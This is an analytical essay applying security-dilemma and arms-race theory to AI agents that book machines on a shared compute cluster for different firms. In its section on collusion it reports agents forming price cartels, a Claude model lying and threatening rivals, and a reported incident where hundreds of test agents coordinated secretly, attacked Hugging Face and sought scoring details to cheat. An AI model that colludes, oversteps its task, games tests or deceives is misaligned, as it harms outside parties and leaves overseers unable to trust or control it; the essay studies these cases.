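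When the agents could block each other, short-sighted agents both did worse side by side, so they had a common interest in keeping apart and the conflict between them became slightly milder. The conflict between far-sighted agents became worse, because the most valuable arrangements for the AI agent were now those in which it could shut the human agent into a dead end. Harris and Suo noticed that this option became valuable fairly abruptly, once a reward one step later was worth more than about 90 percent as much as an immediate one. By analogy, a delegate planning for the whole quarter might see a use for being able to hold up its neighbours that a delegate planning for the next hour would miss.

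Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. They also report that two agents' instrumental values agree perfectly when their goals are identical. Firms sharing a cluster probably fall somewhere in between, since they compete for machines but all want the cluster to keep working.

Neither experiment contains a security dilemma. In the worlds Yang and colleagues built, only the assistant learns, and the bystander never changes its behaviour to protect itself. Harris and Suo let both agents learn, but one after the other, so the human agent never adapts to the AI agent. No agent in either experiment has to judge whether another might attack it. The experiments support the claim that one party's gain can leave another worse off, but not that the other party will respond in kind.

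### Jervis's two questions

An unused permission takes no machines from other firms, but it may still threaten them, depending on what its holder could do with it. Jervis proposed two questions for judging this in the case of states.

The severity of a security dilemma depends partly on whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state can make itself much more secure while making others only slightly less secure, and a neighbour can restore its own security by adding fewer forces than the first state did. If the first state responds, it needs to add even fewer, so the build-up levels off.

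The other question is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also enable it to attack. If they don't, peaceful states can arm themselves in ways that an aggressor would not, which helps them recognise each other. They also get some warning, because a state planning an attack has to acquire different weapons first. And they can agree to ban weapons useful for attack.

Diplomats between the world wars argued about whether anyone could distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought that whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that practical people could see that many things were clearly on one side or the other, even without a fine line between them. Jervis largely agrees with Simon. Forts can't occupy enemy territory and warning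 systems can't destroy anything, while weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

The two questions together give four cases:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offence and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and arms races are likely. | There is a security dilemma, but all states may still be able to feel fairly secure. |
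| Offence and defence look different | There is no security dilemma, but attack is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning. | Doubly stable. |

Jervis thinks that in most periods of history defence had the advantage but looked much like offence, because attacking is usually harder than defending and forts usually come with mobile armies. Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous case, largely because leaders misjudged military technology. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced them that attackers had the advantage, but trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming one. Jervis argues that if leaders had understood this, they would have been in the doubly stable case. Delegates could make a similar mistake if they believed that a hostile pause would ruin a job that could easily recover.

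### Which precautions look threatening on the cluster

A reserve of idle machines is like a fort in that a delegate can't use it to stop another firm's job. It harms other firms only by making machines scarce. The size of the reserve gives some indication of its purpose. A reserve of 40 covers a firm's bad days, but a reserve of 200 has no such obvious explanation. Jervis describes Neville Chamberlain making this kind of inference in January 1939, when Mussolini told him that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. He was right to be suspicious, but Jervis warns that such inferences often go wrong because states underestimate how much they menace others. A delegate may likewise hold 200 spare machines only because its principal is very nervous.

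Administrator rights come closer to the doubly dangerous case. The same permission lets a delegate clear a stalled job or stop a healthy one, and an attacker has the advantage if pausing a job takes a second but recovering it takes hours. The operator could narrow the permission so that a delegate can pause only jobs that have made no progress for an hour. The other firms could then see that their healthy jobs are safe. If a paused job can resume from where it stopped, an attacker gains little by pausing it.

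Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson similarly wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they couldn't start a fight. Jervis notes that this approach doesn't work for more common kinds of weapon. It should work better for software, since an operator can usually divide a permission more easily than an engineer can redesign a gun.

Whether a delegate threatens others by holding credentials, the passwords and keys that open an account, depends largely on whose they are. A delegate that guards its own firm's keys threatens nobody, but it might also keep a copy of another firm's key, perhaps to restart a shared job in an emergency. The copy looks the same whether the delegate plans to help or to sabotage, and it may not appear on any list of permissions, so it resembles a concealed weapon. The other firm can easily defend itself by replacing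 the key, which stops every copy from working. Which side has the advantage therefore depends on how soon that firm discovers the copy.

Monitoring can be as harmless as a warning system. If the operator published a record of every booking and permission, all ten delegates could read it without alarming anyone. But the record wouldn't show what the others plan to do next, which is the information most useful to a delegate. To find it, a delegate might search another firm's account.

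### Why defensive access looks like preparation for attack

Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that states face this problem when they break into each other's computer networks. A state can develop a conventional weapon at home and send it abroad when needed, but to do serious damage to a particular network, it usually has to gain access in advance, study the system and adapt its code to it. So even a state that only wants the option to attack in a future crisis has to start breaking in well before then.

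States also break into networks for purely defensive reasons. Buchanan describes an operation by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, against a group of Chinese hackers who had been stealing secrets. The NSA got into five of the computers the hackers worked from. There it found information on their future targets, as well as the source code of their new tools, which American defenders could use to protect their networks.

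Whoever discovers such an intruder cannot easily judge its intent, because the access needed to watch a network is often enough to damage it. Buchanan points to the attacks that wiped data at the oil company Aramco and at Sony, which required no more access than a defensive intrusion would. The victim might conclude that an attack is imminent, or that the intruder is only preparing for contingencies. According to Buchanan, this is likely to depend on how far the victim trusts the intruder, how important the network is and how threatening the victim finds intrusions in general.

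On the cluster, a delegate might log in to another firm's account to check whether that firm plans to pause other jobs at the end of the quarter. It finds no such plan and leaves, reassured. The other firm's delegate then finds the login in its records. It can tell that the visitor could have deleted its files, but not that the visitor only wanted to read them. It would have less reason to be suspicious if the login were read-only and it could verify that.

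In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), reviewers of Buchanan's book doubted parts of its argument. Rebecca Slayton rejects the common view that attackers have a general advantage in cyberspace and thinks the balance depends on the particular adversaries. The same is probably true on the cluster, where a firm that often saves its work is much harder to hurt than one that doesn't.

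Nina Kollars points out that it is often unclear whether hackers act for a state, for themselves or for both, and that this may make a victim less willing to escalate. Similarly, when a delegate enters another firm's account, that firm can't tell whether the delegate's managers ordered it, the delegate inferred that they would approve, or the delegate made a mistake. The firm therefore has a good reason to ask those managers before it does anything else, since they may not have known about the login and could stop it. Asking only helps if the firm's own delegate waits for an answer.

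### Precautions that threaten nobody

On a cluster with 1,200 machines, enough for all ten firms to have a bad day at once, a firm that reserved 40 would pay a fee and the other firms would lose nothing. But extra machines only solve scarcity. A permission to pause other firms' jobs would be just as threatening on the larger cluster, although fewer delegates would have a reason to ask for it.

Backups are closer to window bars. If a delegate copies its firm's results to the firm's own disks, no other firm loses anything or becomes easier to attack, and the others may even benefit. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and politically stable, so it could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not safely wait, so it interfered in its neighbours' affairs to protect itself. A delegate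 whose job saves its progress every ten minutes is like Britain. A hostile pause can lose it at most ten minutes' work and the time until somebody lifts the pause, so it can usually wait to see what another delegate does with a new permission. A delegate with an unsaved payroll run could lose the whole run, so, like Austria, it cannot safely wait.

Protective measures can sometimes threaten other firms. Backups can crowd them out if storage is scarce, and a copy that includes another firm's data or keys is a threat to that firm. Good protection can also make it safer for its owner to attack others. Jervis quotes the German foreign minister's prediction in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer get in. A delegate would have a similar advantage if it could pause everyone else's jobs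 but nobody could pause its own. Jervis thinks the best situation is one in which a party loses little if others exploit it but loses a lot if cooperation breaks down. Backups alone usually leave a firm in that situation, because it can survive a hostile pause but still needs a working cluster.

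## What changes when the delegates reason alike

The harm a reserve does on the cluster depends on how many delegates book one in the same week. Five reserves of 40 machines use up everything that is free, while one or two would hardly matter. So the harm depends heavily on the correlation between delegates, meaning how often they make the same choice in the same situation.

### Why delegates may act alike

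Ten human managers would differ in temperament and experience. According to the AI company Anthropic's report *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI agents differ only in the model they run on, their scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools) and their context, which includes their instructions. On the cluster, several firms might use the same model, and all the delegates have almost identical mandates and watch the same queue.

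Models from rival companies also have much in common. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train them on similar text and that they share many design features. Delegates can also become more alike after deployment. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson) describes two ways misbehaviour could spread. One agent can pass it to another, or many agents can react in the same way to the same feature of a shared environment. Harmless habits could presumably spread like this as well. If the operator warned that machines might run short next week, all ten delegates would read the warning and might all book.

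In Anthropic's experiments, copies of a single model made many of the same choices. When 30 agents came online together to build a computer game, 18 of them each created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to each other first.

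Duplicate titles do no harm, but in other experiments similarity harmed the agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which drastically reduced their rewards. Anthropic also had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. Agents with no other way to coordinate soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Most of the requests were presumably repeats, so the ratio doesn't measure lost work. Similarity doesn't fully explain the flood of requests, because an agent whose rivals ask constantly has to do the same. A mixed group might also have flooded the queue, though perhaps more slowly.

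Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than this, because they will have different backgrounds and presumably won't all be Claude. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

### Whether a mix of models helps

If the ten firms bought their delegates from different developers, the delegates would probably be less alike, but it is hard to say by how much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models will agree on most correct answers. In one set of questions with three wrong options each, pairs picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more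 often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had different developers and designs, which suggests delegates could become more alike as they improve.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent test, found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. So the operator could not count on a panel of different models to catch a mistake that most of them share.

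These comparisons with chance overstate how alike the models are, because writers of multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong answers tempting, and people fall for the same ones too. Comparisons of forecasting errors have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But the human figures come from earlier research, and an unexpected event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, however differently they reason.

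Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, raise the same kind of objection to a well-known claim that models converge when they write freely. The original research counted two responses as convergent if their similarity score exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of response pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also exceeded this threshold. Pairs in the original data exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. They also found that 80.5 percent of 750 metaphors about time, written by 15 models, compared it to a river. They dispute that the answers form just two groups, but the main worry for a cluster of machines is a single dominant answer.

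The experiment by Ballestero and colleagues comes closest to the delegates' situation, because its choices have a payoff and it includes people for comparison. Players named something, such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. In one version they earned a reward if their answer matched another player's, and in another version they earned it if their answers differed.

| Reward for | Two copies of one model matched | Two people matched |
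| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching | 72% | 31% |
| Differing | 27% | 3.5% |

Two players who picked letters at random would match once in 26 tries. The models often wrote that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure thing too often. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly. The copies did better when told to list many valid answers and pick one at random.

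On the cluster, ten delegates that each look for a quiet hour may all choose the same one. The operator could avoid this by assigning start times at random.

### Why a shared system fails at the peaks

Suppose that on any given day each of the ten delegates makes an extra grab of 40 machines with probability 0.2. The expected number of grabs is 10 × 0.2 = 2, whether or not the delegates are correlated. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that expected number, does depend on the correlation. One delegate's choice has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If every pair of delegates has the same correlation *ρ*, the variance of the total is

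10 × 0.16 × (1 + 9*ρ*),

where the 9 stands for each delegate's nine neighbours. The variance is 1.6 if the delegates are independent, 10.24 at a correlation of 0.6, and 16 if they are identical.

The cluster has 200 free machines, so it can absorb five grabs but not six. How often six or more occur also depends on how the correlation arises. A simple assumption for the middle case is that all ten delegates share a single decision on 60 percent of days and decide independently on the rest, which gives a correlation of exactly 0.6.

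| Correlation | Variance | Days with no grabs | Days with six or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.6 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 10.24 | 52% | 12% |
| 1 | 16 | 80% | 20% |

Average demand is the same in every row, but overloads rise from about one day in 157 to one in five. The identical delegates leave the spare machines idle on four days out of five, and the operator can't save those idle hours for the fifth. To finish every job on time that day, the cluster would need 400 spare machines instead of 200.

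These probabilities are illustrative, and we can't infer the correlation on a real cluster from the measurements above. The table also treats each day separately, but delegates that fail to get machines will try again. If they are alike, they may all try again at the same moment, so that one overload leads to the next.

### Would similar delegates trust each other?

Similarity could also reassure the delegates, and this may be the most serious objection to the whole argument. A delegate that has just booked a reserve knows that it did so to avoid a late job. If it also knows that the other nine run on the same model with almost the same mandate, it can infer that their reserves are most likely precautions too. Butterfield thought that people can't enter into the other side's fear, but a near-copy can infer the others' fear from its own. If that is right, the argument's claim that delegates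 act alike undermines its claim that they can't be sure of each other's purposes.

The objection applies to things that delegates might fear, such as a permission to pause other firms' jobs, though even there it has limits. It does not address scarcity, because a reserve takes machines from the other firms whatever its purpose.

A delegate may still hold a permission after its intentions have changed. Another delegate may have asked for permission to pause its neighbours' jobs only to clear a stalled one, but it will still hold that permission at the end of the quarter, when its firm has a payroll to run. By then the firm may also have changed the delegate's mandate or switched to a different model. If this delegate would pause a neighbour's job to save a payroll, similarity suggests that the other would too. The operator could reduce the problem by letting such permissions expire after a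 day.

Two delegates that run on the same model still have different principals, so their mandates may conflict, and neither can read the other's. Anthropic gave three copies of one model conflicting instructions for the same piece of software. None of the copies knew at the start that the others were there, but they quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose.

Knowing that they reason alike would reassure delegates only if they are peaceable. A delegate that finds itself seriously considering a first strike has reason to think that its copies are considering one too, at about the same time, so this knowledge would alarm a group of nervous delegates.

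It is doubtful that current models draw such conclusions. Ballestero and colleagues told some models that they were playing an identical copy and others that they were playing another person. This changed what the models wrote about the other player, but on average it had little effect on the results.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) found that telling models they were playing against themselves had large but unstable effects. In its game, two models each received 10 points a round and could put some of them into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so each contributed point returned only 0.8 points to the contributor but also gave the other player 0.8. Long and Teplica told some models only that they were playing against another AI agent, and falsely told others that they were playing against themselves.

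When both players were instructed to put the common good first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if it was told it was playing itself. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed 3.9 points more if it was told the same thing, when its instructions were to maximise its own points and GPT-4o's were to serve the common good. Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules each round and no longer asked for reasons. The first effect shrank to 0.5 points, and the second became a decrease of 0.3 points. These models are now old, but trust that disappears when a prompt is reworded would not protect a cluster.

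### Cooperation between near-copies

Developers or principals could instead design delegates to cooperate with others like them. The simplest design is a program that reads the other player's program, cooperates if the two are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another program. But *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) calls this arrangement brittle because it fails unless the two programs are exactly the same.

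*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this condition. Two principals each choose a policy for their agent, and before acting, each agent receives a number that indicates how different the two policies are. The agents don't need to read each other's code. A trusted mediator, such as the cluster's operator, could supply the number.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma, which here can stand for two firms on the cluster. Holding back gives the other firm 3, while hoarding gives the hoarder 1. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both hoard, each gets 1. A lone hoarder gets 4 and leaves the other firm with nothing. Without information about similarity, each firm does better by hoarding, whatever the other does.

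Each firm now chooses a threshold for its delegate, which holds back only if the reported difference is no greater than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each delegate. If both firms choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, so the reported difference never exceeds 1 and both delegates always hold back.

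Suppose one firm tries to gain a little by choosing 0.9. The gap is now 0.1.

- Its own delegate holds back only if the error is at most 0.8, so it hoards 20 percent of the time. This gains the firm 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
- The other delegate holds back only if the error is at most 0.9, so it hoards 10 percent of the time. This costs the first firm 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

The first firm ends up with 2.9 instead of 3. Cheating more would leave it with even less, and a threshold above 1 would only make the other delegate hoard more often, so neither firm has a reason to change its threshold. The arrangement works because a firm can't make its delegate greedier without making it less similar to the other one. It would fail if holding back were worth less than 2 to the other firm, because a little cheating would then leave a firm better off.

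Philosophers have long debated whether a player who faces an exact copy of itself should cooperate because the copy will make the same choice. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid that question by analysing the principals' choice, which is an ordinary strategic problem.

Cooperation is still not guaranteed. If both firms choose a threshold of zero, both delegates always hoard, and neither firm can do better by changing its threshold alone. Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in a more complicated version of the game. In 26 runs without preparation, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. In 28 other runs, each network first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, and 26 of these ended in partial cooperation. The average score was −2.77, where full cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection scores −5.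 The networks cooperated almost fully after this initial training, but partly unlearned cooperation when they trained against each other.

A real cluster would have ten players instead of two. The measure of difference would have to be hard to fake and to compare how the delegates decide in the situation at hand, since two delegates running on the same model can behave quite differently under different mandates. Even the copies of Claude in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma, which were about as similar as agents can be, all defected at once.

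### When cooperation becomes collusion

Cooperation among delegates can also harm people outside the group. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down towards cost. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, since sellers who compete hard also end up at the same price. The test is how far that price is above cost.

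On the cluster, a public record of bookings would help delegates see that each other's reserves were modest. It could also help ten delegates divide the cheapest hours among themselves and keep an eleventh firm out.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents cooperated in a much more serious way. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, and the agents were supposed to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they mainly hoped to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat without failing it.

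About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model. Of 533 agents active on the shared message board during the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

That figure probably overstates how alike the agents were. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and Anderson notes that the ones that found the message board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat. They also exchanged messages, so it is hard to tell how many would have joined without encouragement.

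This bears on how delegates might treat their principals, although none of it was a security dilemma. The agents all worked for one company and did not attack out of fear of each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue access, information and credentials that might be useful to the collective. Wijk and colleagues found that some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Access, information and credentials are convergent instrumental goals, but the agents pursued them for the group. A delegate on the cluster that did the same would be neglecting its own firm.

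Anderson argues that training against one of these failures may encourage the other. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of other agents helped make them defer to one another. Training them to compete can make them ruthless. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to that training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Claude Opus 4.8. If all ten firms used the same model, a change like this would affect all their delegates at once, for better or worse.

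## How a build-up grows with the number of delegates

Delegates can exhaust a cluster even if they act in different weeks. If each one adds a little to its reserve whenever the others' reserves grow, ten cautious delegates can end up with far larger reserves than any of them wanted at first. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began writing equations for this process while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War.

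### Richardson's equations

*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, explains the two-country version. Each country's armaments grow in proportion to its rival's. They shrink in proportion to its own, because arms are tiring and expensive to keep up. A constant term also raises them if the country has grievances, or lowers them if it is content.

The same equations work for *n* equal delegates. If each holds *x*, its holdings change at the rate

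(*n* − 1)*kx* − *ax* + *g*.

Here *k* is how strongly a delegate reacts to each unit that another delegate holds, and *a* is how strongly cost pulls its own holdings down. For delegates, *g* is best read as the inferred wish for a margin, the push that would be there even if nobody else held anything. Holdings stop changing when the rate is zero, which gives

*x* = *g* / (*a* − (*n* − 1)*k*).

The delegates settle at this level only if (*n* − 1)*k* is less than *a*. Otherwise their reactions to each other outweigh the restraining effect of cost, and holdings grow without limit.

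Suppose *a* = 1, *k* = 0.1 and *g* = 1, with time in weeks. A delegate alone on the cluster would settle at 1 unit. Two delegates would settle at 1.11 units each, six at 2 and ten at 10, but eleven would never settle. If a unit is four machines, nine delegates would hold 20 machines each, or 180 in all. Ten would want 40 each, or 400 in all, which is twice what the cluster has free.

None of the ten delegates is aggressive, and each wants only a tenth of a machine more for every machine that another holds. But each responds to nine others, so if all ten want one more machine, each then wants another 0.9 in response, then 0.81 in response to that, and so on. Each delegate ends up wanting 10 more machines, the sum of the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …

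It would be hard to tell early on whether a build-up was going to stop. Starting from nothing, two delegates reach half their final level in less than a week, but ten take about seven weeks. At that point each of the ten holds 5 units, while in a group of eleven, whose build-up never stops, each would hold 7.

The wish for a margin, *g*, matters most at the start, because if *g* is zero and nobody holds a reserve, nobody begins one. Yet the equations also allow a race among parties that would all rather hold less. With twelve delegates and *g* = −1, holdings below 10 units shrink to nothing, but if a rumour of an outage pushed everyone's holdings above 10, they would keep growing. The lecture notes quote Richardson's opinion that much of what people condemn as aggressive intentions is "really only defensiveness", meaning it belongs in *k* rather than *g*.

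Richardson tested the equations on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Under the equations, if the two alliances were alike, the yearly increase should rise in a straight line with the total, and it did almost exactly. But the line had only four points, and spending can also accelerate for domestic reasons. Researchers have since fitted similar equations to many rivalries and have rarely found stable coefficients. So the model is more useful for working out the consequences of a given way of reacting than for forecasting.

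### Does each delegate react to all the others?

The sharp rise at ten delegates comes mainly from the assumption that each delegate reacts to the sum of everyone else's holdings. If each reacted to the average instead, with the same *k* of 0.1, every delegate would settle at 1.11 units, whether there were two or 200. The same would be true if each reacted only to the largest holding among the others.

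The lecture notes describe another variant, in which a country reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. Two such countries always settle at stable levels of arms, so Richardson thought the variant inadequate for states, which do have arms races. With equal delegates, the gaps close and each ends up with 1 unit, the amount it would hold alone. The size of a build-up therefore depends greatly on whether each delegate tries to keep level with its neighbours or to insure itself against all the machines they hold.

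A party has good reason to add up the others' holdings if they might act together. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy as large as the next two combined. Hunter (1980), in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, found that if each of three countries fears an alliance of the other two, the race has no limit. For example, if each wants to match the other two combined, then each wants 20 when all three have 10, and 40 when all three have 20. In Hunter's model, the race stops near parity if two of them are openly allied. On the cluster, a delegate would have some reason to fear that others would combine against it, given how quickly Anthropic's agents formed a price cartel.

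Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued in 1964 that more parties make such races less likely, because each country must divide its attention among more rivals. Kenneth Waltz replied that divided attention leads to miscalculation, and so to war. Wayman tested both views in *Bipolarity and War*, using the major powers from 1816 to 1965. Wars were smaller in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries when two states held most of the power. They were more likely when alliances had hardened into two camps, but only in the twentieth century. How the parties line up seems to matter, as well as how many there are.

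Deutsch and Singer's argument is probably weaker for software. A foreign ministry can't study ten rivals as closely as one, but a delegate can read ten bookings almost as easily as one. A public record of reserves helps delegates see that each reserve is modest, but it also makes it easy for them to react to the total.

The equations also leave out foresight. Richardson said they described what people would do if people did not stop to think. A delegate could foresee that its own reserve will lead nine others to enlarge theirs, and weigh that against the reserve's benefit. Whether it does depends on its design and its mandate.

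### A build-up without fear

Competition for a prize can produce a similar build-up even when nobody feels threatened. Suppose the operator raffles off a block of machines that is worth *V* to every firm. Tickets cost 1 each, and firms can buy as many as they like, with no refunds. Economists call this a Tullock contest.

A firm with *x* of the *S* tickets wins with probability *x*/*S*. One more ticket raises that probability by about (*S* − *x*)/*S*², so the firm should keep buying until *V*(*S* − *x*)/*S*² has fallen to 1, the price of a ticket. If all *n* firms do the same, *S* = *nx*, and each spends

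*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the more general solution for parties that value the prize differently, which reduces to this formula when the values are equal. With a prize of 100, two firms spend 25 each and ten spend 9 each. Here are both models side by side, in units that are not comparable between them:

| Number of delegates | Richardson: each | Richardson: total | Contest: each | Contest: total |
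| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 25 | 50 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 13.9 | 83.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9 | 90 |
| 11 | no limit | no limit | 8.3 | 90.9 |

An observer could easily mistake the contest for a security dilemma, because total spending rises as firms join and every firm regrets the expense. Each of the ten firms pays 9 for a one-in-ten chance at 100, so it expects to gain only 1. If all of them bought a third as many tickets, their chances would be the same and each would expect to gain 7. But a firm that cut back alone would expect to gain less than 1. The agents that flooded the job queue in Anthropic's experiment may have been in a similar contest, with requests as tickets.

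Each party's behavior distinguishes the two. In Richardson's model each delegate holds more as others join, while in the contest each firm spends less. If the other nine firms raised their total spending from 81 to 90, the tenth should cut its own from 9 to about 4.9, because extra spending now adds less to its chance of winning. A frightened delegate would instead increase its holdings when the others increased theirs.

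However, the equilibrium may be a poor predictor of how real agents behave. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that language-model agents tended to cooperate instead of playing the equilibrium when their prompts covered several rounds and made clear that one side's gain need not be the other's loss.

Reassurance doesn't reduce spending in a contest, because the competitors aren't acting out of fear. The operator has to make the prize smaller, for instance by adding machines, or hand out blocks by rota instead of awarding them to whoever spends most. Raising the ticket price doesn't save the firms money. If the price doubles for everyone, each firm buys half as many tickets and spends the same amount, which helps only if the tickets are requests that clog the queue. A rota for spare blocks wouldn't resolve a security dilemma, because delegates would be just as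 worried about who could pause their jobs.

### What happens when one delegate holds back

Jervis set out two accounts of conflict between states in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security, so threats make matters worse and concessions can help. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and looks for signs of weakness, so concessions encourage it and firmness keeps the peace. The usual example of the spiral model is Europe before 1914, and that of the deterrence model is Europe in the 1930s. Jervis did not think either model was right in general. Which one applies depends on what the adversary wants.

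Suppose one of the ten delegates gives up its whole reserve and the others can see this. If the others hold machines out of fear, as in Richardson's model, each eventually reduces its reserve from 10 units to 5. About half of that reduction happens in the first three and a half weeks, so an operator who tried this for a few days would learn little. If one of the others is greedy, it takes the freed machines and perhaps asks for more. In the contest, each of the remaining nine raises its spending slightly, from 9 to 9.88. So if the others take more after one delegate holds back, they may be greedy or may just be competing for a prize with one fewer rival.

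Randall Schweller argued in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996) that states arm because some of them are greedy and want to expand. If every state wanted only security, he reasoned, none would have anything to fear from the others, and they would have little reason to arm. On this view, many supposed security dilemmas are ordinary conflicts with an aggressor.

The objection applies even to loyal delegates, because they can serve greedy firms. A firm might want spare machines to rent out, or to make a competitor miss a deadline. A delegate that acquired them would be following its mandate, and neighbouring delegates would be right to worry. But Schweller's argument also depends on the parties knowing that nobody is greedy. Ten harmless delegates can still build up against each other if each allows for one bad neighbour.

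Under Richardson's model, a greedy delegate would be hard to pick out of a large group. Suppose one delegate has a *g* of 2 and the others have a *g* of 1. With two delegates, the greedy one settles at 2.12 units and the other at 1.21. With ten, the greedy one settles at 11.8 and the others at 10.9. Most of what each delegate holds in the larger group is a response to the rest, so the greedy one has only 8 percent more machines than the others despite having twice their *g*. An operator would learn more by asking the firms what the reserves are for.

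Scholars of states still disagree about how much greed matters. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that it nearly always makes them compete, so greed isn't needed to explain it. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, criticises the assumption that states pursue security, because states can survive under many policies, including reckless ones. A reckless delegate might survive too, if its firm sees that jobs are never late and doesn't see what the neighbours lose. Fearon treats greed as a matter of degree. In his model of arming, the less rivals care about gaining territory and the more the technology favours defence, the more likely they are to build up to a stable level instead of fighting.

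### What slows a build-up

Near the point where holdings stop settling, small changes have large effects. If *a* rises from 1 to 1.1, ten delegates settle at 5 units each instead of 10, and eleven settle at 10 instead of growing forever. An operator could raise *a* by charging more per machine as a reserve gets larger. A flat fee per machine lowers *g* instead, because it makes every machine less attractive by the same amount. If the fee halves *g*, ten delegates also settle at 5, but eleven keep building up without limit, at half the speed. To stop them, the fee has to cancel the wish for a margin altogether.

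A fixed budget stops the build-up at whatever the firm can afford, much as a quota from the operator would, though nervous delegates would still spend all of it. Diminishing returns slow the build-up more gradually, because a delegate with enough machines for its worst day has little use for more. But they don't always reduce competition. Dickson et al. show that in contests where each further gain matters much less than the last, parties spend little relative to the value of a large prize but can spend more on a small prize than it is worth. Firms might therefore compete hardest when they are only a few machines short.

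The managers who pay for the machines may be the most natural check on a build-up, but they learn what it costs late. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) finds that once decisions lag by more than a certain time, a steady level of arms becomes unstable, and the two countries may go through endless cycles instead. Something similar could happen if a delegate builds up a reserve after a scare, its manager orders a cut a month later, and the delegate rebuilds the reserve at the next scare.

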